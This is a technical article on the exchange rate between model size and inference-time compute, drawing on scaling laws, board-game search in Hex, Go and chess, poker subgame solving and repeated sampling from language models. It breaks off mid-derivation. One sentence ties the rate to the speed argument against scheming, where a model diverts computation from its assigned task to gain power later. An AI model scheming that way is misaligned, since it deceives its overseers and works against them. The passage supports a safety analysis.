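# The exchange rate between model parameters and inference-time compute

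## What is exchanged and how a rate is measured

The exchange rate between model parameters and inference-time compute is the factor of extra computation a smaller AI model needs while answering to perform as well as a larger one. For example, if a language model a quarter the size of another reaches the same test score by writing sixteen times as much reasoning before each answer, the rate is sixteen for a fourfold cut in size. Researchers have measured such rates in board games, in language-model reasoning and inside network architectures. Their figures are hard to compare, mostly because the researchers count different things.

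### What one token costs

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Most of the numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, which training sets and which stay fixed afterwards. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Producing each token takes one forward pass, in which the computer runs the latest token through the network's layers to get a probability for each possible next token, then picks one. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 1,000 forward passes.

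Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOPs (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) worked out this count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* for the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token, because it adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOPs.

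*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By these formulas, its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, and a 1,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴. Chinchilla could therefore write about four billion such answers before answering had used more compute than training.

The 2N figure is an approximation. The full count adds a term for attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier tokens, and this term grows with the length of the text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) confirms that the total approaches 2N only for large models or short texts, so the approximation is poor for a small model that reasons at length. In the architecture that Kaplan and colleagues analysed, the attention term equals 2N once the text is twelve times as long as the network is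 wide, which is about 25,000 tokens for a width of 2,048. Beyond that length, 2N is less than half of the small model's actual compute per token.

"Size" is also ambiguous, because some networks route each token through only a fraction of their parameters. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters in total, but only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion are active on any one token. The larger model takes up 5.6 times as much storage but uses only 1.4 times as much compute per token. A rate quoted per parameter would therefore differ greatly depending on whether it used total or active parameters.

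### Scaling laws and the square-root rule

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs in order to predict a model's loss, meaning its average error at guessing the next token. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The fitted exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because they are small, loss falls slowly as N or D grows. Doubling N, for example, reduces A/N^α by about a fifth and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

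When training compute C = 6ND is fixed, adding parameters (N) means training on fewer tokens (D). Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative to zero gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues got an exponent of 0.46 this way, and 0.50 and 0.49 by two methods that do not assume the formula. These values are close to a square-root rule, under which quadrupling training compute roughly doubles both the best model size and the number of training tokens. The best ratio is roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

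The square-root rule has held up fairly well, though it looked insecure at first because Kaplan and colleagues had earlier put the exponent at 0.73. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the original model sizes can be read in three ways, up to 15.2% apart, and found a ratio near 20 tokens per parameter under each. But the rule describes models that need little compute to train for their quality, and developers now mostly want models that need little compute to run. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they deliberately overtrain small models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that published models shrink by a factor of 0.58 a year relative to the size the rule recommends. For current models, the rule therefore gives only a rough conversion from parameters to training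 compute.

### Ways to spend more on an answer

Once training is over, the parameter count N is fixed, and a developer who wants better answers has to use more compute per question. The simplest way is to make more attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 0.65 probability of solving it at least once in ten tries. Making k attempts takes k times as much compute as making one, and a verifier, such as a set of software tests, a proof checker or another model, still has to pick out the correct attempt.

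Tree search uses the computation on partial solutions instead. A program extends a game position or an unfinished argument in several directions, scores the results and continues from the promising ones, running a forward pass for nearly every position it scores. In longer reasoning, the model generates more tokens in a single attempt before the final answer, and each token takes at least 2N floating-point operations.

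A developer can also increase the compute used per token by running each token through some of the network's layers twice, which reuses their parameters and adds none. Repeating m of a network's n layers multiplies the compute per token by (n + m)/n (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026, *There Is No Free Loop*). For example, repeating 6 of 24 layers multiplies it by 1.25.

### Moving along a curve of equal performance

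On a chart of inference budget against model size, all the combinations that reach the same score form a line. An exchange rate describes movement along that line: when model size falls by some factor, it gives the factor by which the budget has to rise.

Over a limited range, performance is often close to linear in the logarithm of each resource:

performance = a·ln N + b·ln T + constant,

where T is the inference budget, for now counted in tokens. To stay on the line, whatever a change in ln N takes away, a change in ln T has to give back. A 1% increase in T therefore has the same effect as a (b/a)% increase in N. The ratio b/a is the exchange exponent. Read the other way round, cutting the size by a factor r requires r^(a/b) times as many tokens.

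Suppose, for example, that a is 10 points and b is 5 points on some test, and that an 8-billion-parameter model writes 1,000 tokens per question. Replacing it with a 2-billion-parameter model lowers the score by 10 × ln 4, or 13.9 points. Writing 16 times as many tokens raises the score by 5 × ln 16, which is also 13.9 points. The smaller model therefore matches the larger one at 16,000 tokens per question, and the exchange exponent is 0.5.

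The straight-line form can't hold everywhere, since it promises any score to any model that writes for long enough. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* puts the workable range at often a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside it. One can see how this comes about in a formula from Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, who take the loss formula above and add a term G/k^γ for k samples. On that formula the exchange exponent between samples and size is

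(γG/k^γ) / (αA/N^α).

The exponent falls as the model shrinks and the number of samples grows, because a smaller model raises the denominator and more samples lower the numerator. Eventually the sampling term is close to zero and more samples no longer help, so the curve bends into an L. This limit comes from the fitted formula, however. If the samples were truly independent and every problem had a non-zero chance of success, pass@k would gradually approach 1. Ruiloba Portilla also finds rough L-shapes in the benchmark scores of recent models.

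An exponent is therefore a local slope, and it also depends on the task and method. Zhao (2026) argues in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a single global exponent for test-time compute is less stable than a family of exponents, one for each combination of task, verifier and inference policy.

### One pair of models, four rates

The invented example gave an exponent of 0.5 because it compared parameters with tokens. Comparing compute gives different figures for the same two models at the same score. Each token from the 2-billion-parameter model takes a quarter as many FLOPs as one from the large model, so its 16,000 tokens take only 4 times the FLOPs of the large model's 1,000. If both models follow the square-root rule, training the small one took a sixteenth of the compute used to train the large one.

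| What the smaller model gives up | How inference is counted | Reduction | Extra inference needed | Exchange exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Tokens | 4× | 16× | 0.5 |
| Parameters | FLOPs | 4× | 4× | 1 |
| Training compute | Tokens | 16× | 16× | 1 |
| Training compute | FLOPs | 16× | 4× | 2 |

The exponent varies fourfold between the rows even though the models are the same. A reader who saw "0.5" in one article and "2" in another could easily conclude that the evidence conflicts.

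Published rates mostly concern training compute. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that in the board game Hex, ten times the training compute replaces about fifteen times the test-time compute. Ruiloba Portilla reports that recent language models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOPs need 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while those trained with 10²⁵ need 111,300. That is a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude (the post gives 1.4, apparently by mistake), and an exponent of 0.86. The close match with Hex is probably luck, because the GPQA figure averages the top scorers in each band of training compute, and these models differ in much besides compute.

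Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a broader range, with ten times the inference compute often helping as much as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. That is an exponent of 0.5 to 1 in training compute, but only 0.25 to 0.5 in model size under the square-root rule.

The other choice is what to hold equal when comparing two models. If both models in the example get 1,000 tokens, the large one leads by 13.9 points. If both get the same FLOPs, the small model gets 4,000 tokens and the lead shrinks to 6.9 points. If b were 12 instead of 5, the small model would lead by 2.8 points at equal FLOPs but still trail by 13.9 at equal tokens. The smaller model is the better use of a fixed inference budget when the exponent, counted in parameters and tokens, is above 1, and the larger model is better when it is below 1. Roberts and colleagues use the equal-FLOPs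 convention. A budget of 140 billion FLOPs per token served covers one sample from a 70-billion-parameter model or ten from a 7-billion-parameter model.

One can go further and hold the *total* equal, training included. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compares a small model with one that has M times the parameters and the same training data. Whatever the large model would have cost in extra training, the small one may now spend on answering, so its inference compute can grow by a factor of

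M + 3(D_pretrain/D_inference)(M − 1),

where the two D's are the tokens used in pretraining and the tokens generated over the period of use. With M at 14, the formula allows the small model about 16 times its normal inference compute if it will generate 22 tokens for every pretraining token. If it will generate only 0.16, the allowance is about 258 times. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, the small model tended to do better with light use or on easier questions, and the large one with heavy use or on hard questions. The verdict can thus depend on how many customers turn up.

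Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, hold quality fixed and minimise the total compute used for training and inference. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of inference can save 17% of all compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. By the 2N rule, the smaller model saves 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs at inference. The net saving is 1.7 × 10²², so about 0.7 × 10²² goes into the longer training. Because the smaller model uses more training compute in this case, a rate measured for reducing parameters cannot be used as a rate for reducing training compute.

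Budgets can also be measured in tokens or waiting time instead of FLOPs. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on the MATH-500 problems. One long chain of reasoning used tokens more efficiently than a majority vote over parallel attempts, but the vote reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster because the attempts run side by side.

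Even after the budget is defined, a measured rate partly depends on how well each model uses it. Sukthanker and Cameron trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model with repeated layers and a matching model without them, on the same data. The repeated layers raised average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks from 44.2% to 48.3%. But the model without repeated layers reached 54% with a rule that cuts the reasoning off in time to write an answer, which adds no computation per token. When both models used the rule and the same inference FLOPs, the one with repeated layers still led, 57.3% to 54.8%. A baseline that uses its budget poorly makes extra computation look like a better substitute for size than it is.

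A developer who knows the rate for a task can work out whether a large model that answers briefly or a small one that works at length would reach a given score more cheaply. The same rate can be used to estimate how much performance a model loses when it diverts computation from its assigned task. The speed argument against scheming (performing well in training as a means to gain power later) depends on how large that loss is.

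## Tree search in board games

The exchange rate is easiest to measure in board games, because the rules determine the winner, programs can play each other millions of times, and experimenters can set the amount of search. Most measurements come from programs built like AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, shogi and Go.

### How AlphaZero combines a network with search

An AlphaZero-type program has one neural network, which takes a position and returns two outputs. The policy is a probability for each move. The value is an estimate of how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The program could simply play the move with the highest policy probability, which takes a single forward pass. Normally it runs a Monte Carlo tree search first, building a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game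 of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the procedure for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of this type:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree. At each step it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions it has already examined beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + n), where P is the move's policy probability and n is the number of times the search has taken the move before.
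2. On reaching a position outside the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it once.
3. It carries the resulting value back up the path and updates Q and n for every move along the way.
4. After a set number of repetitions, it chooses a real move, favouring the moves that the search took most often.

The search first explores moves with a high policy probability, but their bonus shrinks with every visit, so the search shifts to other moves unless the values of the positions that follow stay high. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains that search can therefore overturn the network's initial ranking of moves, for example when a promising move turns out to allow a strong reply.

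Training uses the same search. AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters and played against itself, with 1,600 search repetitions per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Training then adjusted the parameters to bring the policy closer to the move probabilities produced by the search, and the value closer to the game's actual result. In effect, the network learns to approximate in one pass the result of a 1,600-pass search, and the next round of searches starts from better predictions.

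Anyone running the finished program can change the number of repetitions without retraining the network. Each repetition adds about one position, or node, to the tree and takes about one forward pass. Test-time compute is therefore the number of nodes times the compute per forward pass, much as a language model's is the number of tokens times 2N. A larger network uses more compute per node.

### Jones's experiment with Hex

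In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and Jones saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. In the main experiment, every search had 64 nodes, both in training and in the evaluation matches.

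Each snapshot played 1,024 matches against each of its rivals, and the results determined its Elo rating. In the Elo system, the difference between two ratings predicts the score, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Since only differences matter, adding the same number to every rating changes no prediction. Jones fixed the scale by assigning a rating of zero to MoHex, an existing program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The best trained agents were on a par with MoHex, so the top of the scale is known.

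Between random and perfect play, the best rating achieved for a given amount of training compute rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in that compute. This rate was the same for all board sizes, but larger boards needed more compute before ratings began to rise, and each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 node to 512. For a given snapshot, the rating followed an S-curve against the logarithm of the search size. Lines of equal rating were roughly straight on logarithmic axes for training and test-time compute, and their slope shows that ten times more training compute could replace about fifteen times the test-time compute. This exchange stops at a single node, where the network plays without looking ahead. The 512-fold range of search sizes was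 therefore equivalent to at most a 200-fold difference in training compute, since 512 is about 15 to the power 2.3 and 10 to the power 2.3 is about 200.

Jones estimates that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. The same figure comes from a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws A numbers and the other B, each of the A + B numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability A/(A + B), which is 2/3 when A is twice B. Jones suggests that Hex may work similarly. Doubling an agent's compute would double the number of strategies it can draw on, and the agent that finds the better strategy would win.

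The toy model fits the data only loosely. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that it makes the odds of winning proportional to compute, whereas Jones's data imply odds proportional to compute to the power of about 1.3. At 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, a player with twice its opponent's compute should win about 70% of games. In their own experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five tokens on a board with rotating quarters, the power was only 0.55, which works out at 59%. Jones called the match with the toy model serendipity on the evidence available, and that still seems right.

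### From training compute to parameters

The Hex rate relates training compute, not parameters, to test-time FLOPs. Jones varied training length as well as network width and depth, so a tenfold increase in training compute could have gone into any of them.

Converting this rate to parameters requires an assumption about how much of the training compute went into network size. Under the square-root rule, ten times the training compute means √10, or about 3.2, times the parameters, so each node takes about 3.2 times as many FLOPs. If total test-time FLOPs fall by a factor of 15, the number of nodes must fall by a factor of 15 × √10, or about 47. Conversely, a network with about a third of the parameters would need about 47 times as many nodes to play equally well. The exchange exponent is 0.43 between parameters and FLOPs, and 0.30 between parameters and nodes. The node counts and exponents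 are derived using the square-root rule, which Jones did not test.

The assumption is less reliable for board games than for language models, where the rule comes from training on a fixed supply of text. An AlphaZero program makes its own training data by searching, which uses almost all of the compute. Neumann and Gros count about 2,000 forward passes for each backward pass. In their two games, the best network size grew as training compute to the power 0.62 or 0.63, somewhat faster than a square root. The table also applies the Hex rate under their exponent and under the two extreme cases.

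| Where ten times the training compute goes | Parameters | Nodes | Exponent, parameters against FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only into longer training | unchanged | 15× fewer | none |
| Square-root rule | 3.2× more | 47× fewer | 0.43 |
| Growth found by Neumann and Gros | 4.2× more | 63× fewer | 0.53 |
| Only into a larger network | 10× more | 150× fewer | 0.85 |

Neumann and Gros also ran a more direct test in Connect Four, giving fully trained agents of different sizes the same FLOPs per move, so the smallest networks could search up to a hundred times as many nodes as the largest. Among the smaller networks, strength still rose steadily with size. The trend broke down above a certain size, which tended to be larger when the budget was larger. Presumably a very large network on a small budget can't search enough nodes to look ahead.

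In Connect Four, larger networks won at equal FLOPs, which implies that the exponent between parameters and nodes is below 1. This agrees in direction with the derived 0.30, but the result gives no figure to compare. When every network searched 300 nodes per move, strength grew as parameters to the power 0.88, or about 350 Elo for ten times the size. It grew significantly more slowly at equal FLOPs, where smaller networks could search more nodes, so search did help them.

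Larger models do not always play better, either. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), which adds Oware and checkers to these two games, describes inverse scaling, in which larger models fail to improve. This happens when end-game positions are among the most frequent in the data. The larger networks shift towards these less important positions and get worse at the early game. An exchange rate between parameters and inference-time compute is not meaningful in a range where adding parameters does not improve play.

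### Go and chess with and without search

The best-known demonstration of search comes from the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues entered two versions in a tournament, one that searched for five seconds per move and one that simply played the move its network rated most probable. The version without search reached 3,055 Elo, a little below the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. The version with search reached 5,185. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the other.

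This comparison isolates what search adds, because the network is the same with and without it. But it involves only one network, so it can't show how much larger a network would have to be to make up the difference. Slopes from other games don't settle this, because they give very different estimates. At the Hex slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training compute, closing the gap would take about 18,000 times the training compute. At the slope of about 220 for Connect Four and Pentago, it would take about five billion times.

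Chess has better data on the effect of model size. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers to predict the win probabilities that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, had calculated by searching. Their programs score every legal move once and play the best one, without searching ahead. The tournament Elo ratings were 2,025 with 9 million parameters, 2,259 with 136 million, and 2,299 with 270 million. The 30-fold increase in size added 274 Elo, or about 185 per tenfold increase.

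The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type, each in three versions.

| Program | Policy only | Value only, no further search | 400 search repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Going from one forward pass to 400 gained AlphaZero 693 Elo and Leela 566, or roughly 270 and 220 per tenfold increase in nodes. Dividing these by the 185 for size would give an exchange exponent above 1, whereas the exponent for Hex is below 1, but this ratio is little better than a guess. The comparisons within each family of networks are controlled, but the ratio combines a slope for size from one family with a slope for search from another. Ruoss and colleagues warn that some conclusions hold only within their own family of models. Their transformers also learned from a teacher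 rated about 2,700, which may have flattened the gains from size.

The network size needed to reach a given strength also depends on the network's design. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, built a 6-million-parameter network that uses 214 million FLOPs per move and rated it at 2,105. On the same scale, the 9-million-parameter transformer of Ruoss and colleagues scored 2,007 while using 14.2 billion FLOPs per move. Much of the advantage seems to come from a better way of encoding how the squares relate to each other. Changing only this encoding raised the accuracy of the network's move predictions by 1.83 percentage points, whereas doubling the network's size would have added about 1.5.

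Monroe and Chalmers also give a case where extra computation at test time helps very little. Their 240-million-parameter network scored 2,347 with a single pass per move. Evaluating every legal move took 20 times as much compute and added 38 points. Going from 6 million to 240 million parameters took 60 times as much compute and added 242 points, though the larger network also had more training data.

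Even an enormous search can misjudge a position. In one computer tournament game, Leela reached a fortress, a position that looks lost but in which the opponent can make no progress. Stockfish searched 11 billion nodes and still evaluated the position as an easy win for itself, as it did for over 100 moves. In a single pass, the 240-million-parameter network rated the position a draw and gave 92.8% probability to the only move that holds it. This anecdote doesn't measure the exchange rate, since Stockfish's search is very different from AlphaZero's, but it does suggest that the pattern recognition in a trained network is sometimes hard to replace by searching more nodes.

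The Leela network that *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) analyses plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone, but the top engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their April 2026 ratings as 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela.

### The poker comparison

By far the largest figure in circulation comes from poker. In an October 2024 talk, *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, Noam Brown, now at OpenAI, equated 20 seconds of thinking per hand with making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Brown had worked on poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University, including Claudico, which lost to four professionals in 2015. According to VoiceTube's transcript of the talk, Claudico had played almost a trillion hands in preparation but took only about 10 milliseconds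 over each decision.

The figure comes from a remark in a talk, but the comparison is based on a controlled experiment. The poker scaling chart in Brown's lecture slides (*RL for LLMs*, 2026) cites *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). Full two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve in advance. Programs of the time therefore sorted similar hands into groups called buckets and computed one strategy per bucket. Together, these strategies formed a blueprint for the whole game, and adding buckets made the blueprint finer and larger. Brown and Sandholm added a search during play that recalculates a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand.

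They measured exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses to a perfect opponent than ideal play would. It is measured in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, and lower is better. The table gives their results for three reduced versions of hold'em, with the search method that did best overall.

| Game | 200 buckets, no search | Most buckets tested, no search | 200 buckets with search |
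|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) | 9.6 |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) | 49.1 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) | 113.3 |

In the two flop games, search was worth slightly less than a 150-fold increase in buckets. In turn hold'em it was worth more than the 100-fold increase that Brown and Sandholm tested. Each tenfold increase in buckets had cut exploitability by 26% to 32%. If that rate held, the blueprint would need a few hundred thousand times as many buckets to match the search. The 100,000 in the talk may come from a similar calculation. But the game has only 55 million distinct situations per betting sequence on the turn, about 276,000 for each of the original 200 buckets, so the extrapolation extends to roughly one bucket per situation, which is the full game.

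Buckets are also a poor stand-in for parameters. A blueprint is a table that stores a separate strategy for each bucket, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters in every position and can apply what it learned from one hand to another. Even the measured factors of 100 to 150 are therefore weak evidence of how much larger a neural network would have to be. The experiment only switched search on or off, so it doesn't show how the benefit changes with search time. The show notes to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview with Brown, equate one unit of test-time compute with a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in size, but don't define the unit.

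Search can also make a poker strategy worse. The best strategy for the rest of a hand depends on what the opponent could have gained by playing differently earlier. The simplest search method ignores this and assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far. With 30,000 buckets in large flop hold'em, this method raised exploitability from 41 to 397, while the more careful methods lowered it.

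### Why the exchange works in games

Jones had expected a given improvement in play to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggests that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play over all the positions it might meet. Training therefore takes more compute for the same gain, but the gain lasts, whereas the program has to run a new search at every move.

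Training compute and search compute trade off at similar ratios, but the absolute amounts are very far apart. Jones found that a network with 500,000 parameters can play perfectly on the 9×9 board, using about 500,000 FLOPs per node. A 480-node search therefore takes 240 million FLOPs, and cutting that by a factor of 15 saves 224 million per move. If a developer achieved that cut by increasing training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, about the amount used in the largest Hex training runs, the savings would equal the extra training compute after about 400 million moves.

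Games also suit search unusually well. The rules specify exactly which moves are legal and what position each one leads to, so a program can look 20 moves ahead without getting the state of the board wrong. The network's value estimates may be wrong, but the result of every finished game is a correct label to train on, and a program can generate as many games as it has compute for. In the Latent Space interview, Brown adds that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. He says this guarantee disappears outside such games.

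A language model working through a proof or a legal argument has no rulebook that lists the valid next steps, and often no final score. To search as a board-game program does, it needs a verifier to replace both, and the verifier's mistakes limit how much extra computation can improve the results.

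## Repeated sampling from a smaller language model

The simplest way to use more inference-time compute is to have a language model write several complete answers to the same question. If one of them is correct and someone can tell which, a weak model with many attempts may do as well as a stronger model with one. The number of attempts needed depends mostly on how difficulty is distributed across the questions.

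### From success rates to sample counts

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so its attempts at a question differ. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives the earlier formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A small model with p = 0.02 matches a large model that gets 20% of questions right at the first attempt when 0.98^k = 0.8, which gives k = ln 0.8 / ln 0.98, or about 11 samples. If the large model has ten times as many parameters, each of its tokens takes ten times as many FLOPs, so 11 small-model answers take about 1.1 times as much compute as one large-model answer of the same length. When success is rare, pass@k is close to kp, so the number of samples needed is close to the ratio of the two success rates. The small model therefore needs roughly as many FLOPs to match the large one if a tenfold cut in size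 also cuts the success rate tenfold.

This calculation assumes that every question is equally hard for the small model. If half of the questions are instead impossible for the model and it solves each of the others with p = 0.04, its average is still 2%, but pass@k becomes ½(1 − 0.96^k). Reaching 20% then takes 13 samples, and pass@k cannot exceed 50%.

Real benchmarks usually contain questions of varying difficulty. Statisticians often model this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The last column of the table uses a Beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 9.8. Its mean is also 2%, but about 43% of the questions have a success probability below one in a thousand.

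| Large model's score | Samples if p = 0.02 throughout | Samples if half have p = 0.04 and half p = 0 | Samples under the Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 13 | 19 |
| 40% | 25 | 39 | 110 |
| 60% | 45 | impossible | 910 |
| 90% | 114 | impossible | 940,000 |

The small model has the same single-attempt score in all three columns, so that score is a poor predictor of how many samples it needs. After k attempts, the unsolved questions are mostly those with p below about 1/k. The exchange rate at high scores therefore depends on how many very hard questions there are.

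*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) made this exact. If the density of questions near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), then −ln(pass@k) falls as k^(−b) once k is large, and the converse holds under mild conditions. The Beta distribution in the table has b = 0.2, so once most questions are solved, taking ten times as many samples removes only about 37% of the remaining failures. The paper tested the pattern on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, using Pythia, a family of small research models. For each problem, −ln(pass@k) fell exponentially with k, but the figure for the whole set fell only as a power of k because the hardest problems slowed the decline.

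Those hard problems are also the hardest to measure, because when a model has failed a question 100 times, p might be 0.001 or zero. In the table, the half-unsolvable case and the Beta case are similar at 20% but very different at 60%, so a short trial could easily mistake one for the other. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that the standard ways of fitting these curves predict poorly from limited data. They recommend using a larger share of the samples on the harder problems. An exchange rate measured on one benchmark also doesn't carry over to another, because single-attempt success rates are specific to both the benchmark and the model (*Item Response Scaling Laws*, 2026).

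### Llama models at equal compute

The best-known measurements are from 2024, before most developers trained models to reason at length. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 answers per question from two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. By the 2N rule, the smaller model can write about nine answers with the compute the larger model uses for one. Their own compute count adds the attention term and includes reading the question only once, however many answers follow.

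At every FLOP budget, the 8-billion-parameter model had a higher pass@k than the 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, and MiniF2F (mathematics stated in the formal language Lean). On the fourth dataset, CodeContests (competitive programming problems), the 70-billion-parameter model almost always had the higher pass@k. The exchange exponent between parameters and samples was therefore above 1 on the three mathematics datasets and mostly below 1 on CodeContests.

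Other results from the same experiments suggest that very hard problems explain the difference. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. If each sample had had a 0.02% chance of solving any given problem, 10,000 samples would have solved about 86% of them. Most of the problems must therefore have been far harder for Gemma than the average suggests. Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters solved none in 10,000 attempts, so they have no measurable exchange rate on that dataset. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code, but on MATH the 160-million-parameter Pythia model went from 0.27% to 57% with the same increase in samples.

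They also noticed that when pass@k is plotted against the logarithm of k, models from one family trace curves of about the same shape, with the smaller model's curve further to the right. Because the axis is logarithmic, this shift means the smaller model needs roughly the same multiple of the larger one's samples to reach any given score. One would expect this if shrinking the model reduced the chance of success by about the same factor on every problem. When the pattern holds, a single number describes the exchange rate between two models.

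In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On logarithmic axes, −ln(pass@k) fell more steeply with k for models trained with more compute. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but both can be true, because if a curve gets steeper as k grows, shifting it to the left makes it steeper at any given k.

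Some of the small model's success could be luck, because Brown and colleagues checked only the final answers on GSM8K and MATH. One GSM8K problem had a wrong answer in the key. The 70-billion-parameter model never produced that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, but the 8-billion-parameter model did and was marked correct. The researchers read 105 of the smaller model's GSM8K solutions that had been marked correct. Over 90% used valid reasoning, so luck probably explains little of its success on that benchmark.

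Brown and colleagues also compared costs in dollars on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6% of the bugs, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.7%. These are 2024 prices and include whatever margins the companies charged, so they can't be converted into a rate between parameters and compute.

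### One law for size, training and samples

Brown and colleagues took their models ready-made. A developer who knows in advance how many attempts a model will get can also choose its size and the length of its training. Roberts and colleagues worked out in April 2026 how to choose all three together. Their first model is the loss formula with the added term for samples:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

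Here L is the average of −ln(pass@k) over the questions in a task. An inference budget of C FLOPs per token served allows k = C/(2N) samples, so the last term becomes G(2N/C)^γ. A larger model is better at each attempt, which lowers A/N^α, but the same budget allows fewer attempts, which raises the last term.

With D fixed, a 1% increase in k lowers L by 0.01 × γG/k^γ, and a 1% increase in N lowers it by 0.01 × αA/N^α. Their ratio is the exchange exponent given earlier,

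γGk^(−γ) / (αAN^(−α)).

Each doubling of the number of samples, k, divides the exponent by 2^γ. If γ were 0.3, the exponent at 100 samples would be a quarter of its value at one sample. The first few samples therefore replace much more model size than later ones. With the inference budget and D fixed, shrinking the model to draw more samples improves performance until the exponent falls to 1.

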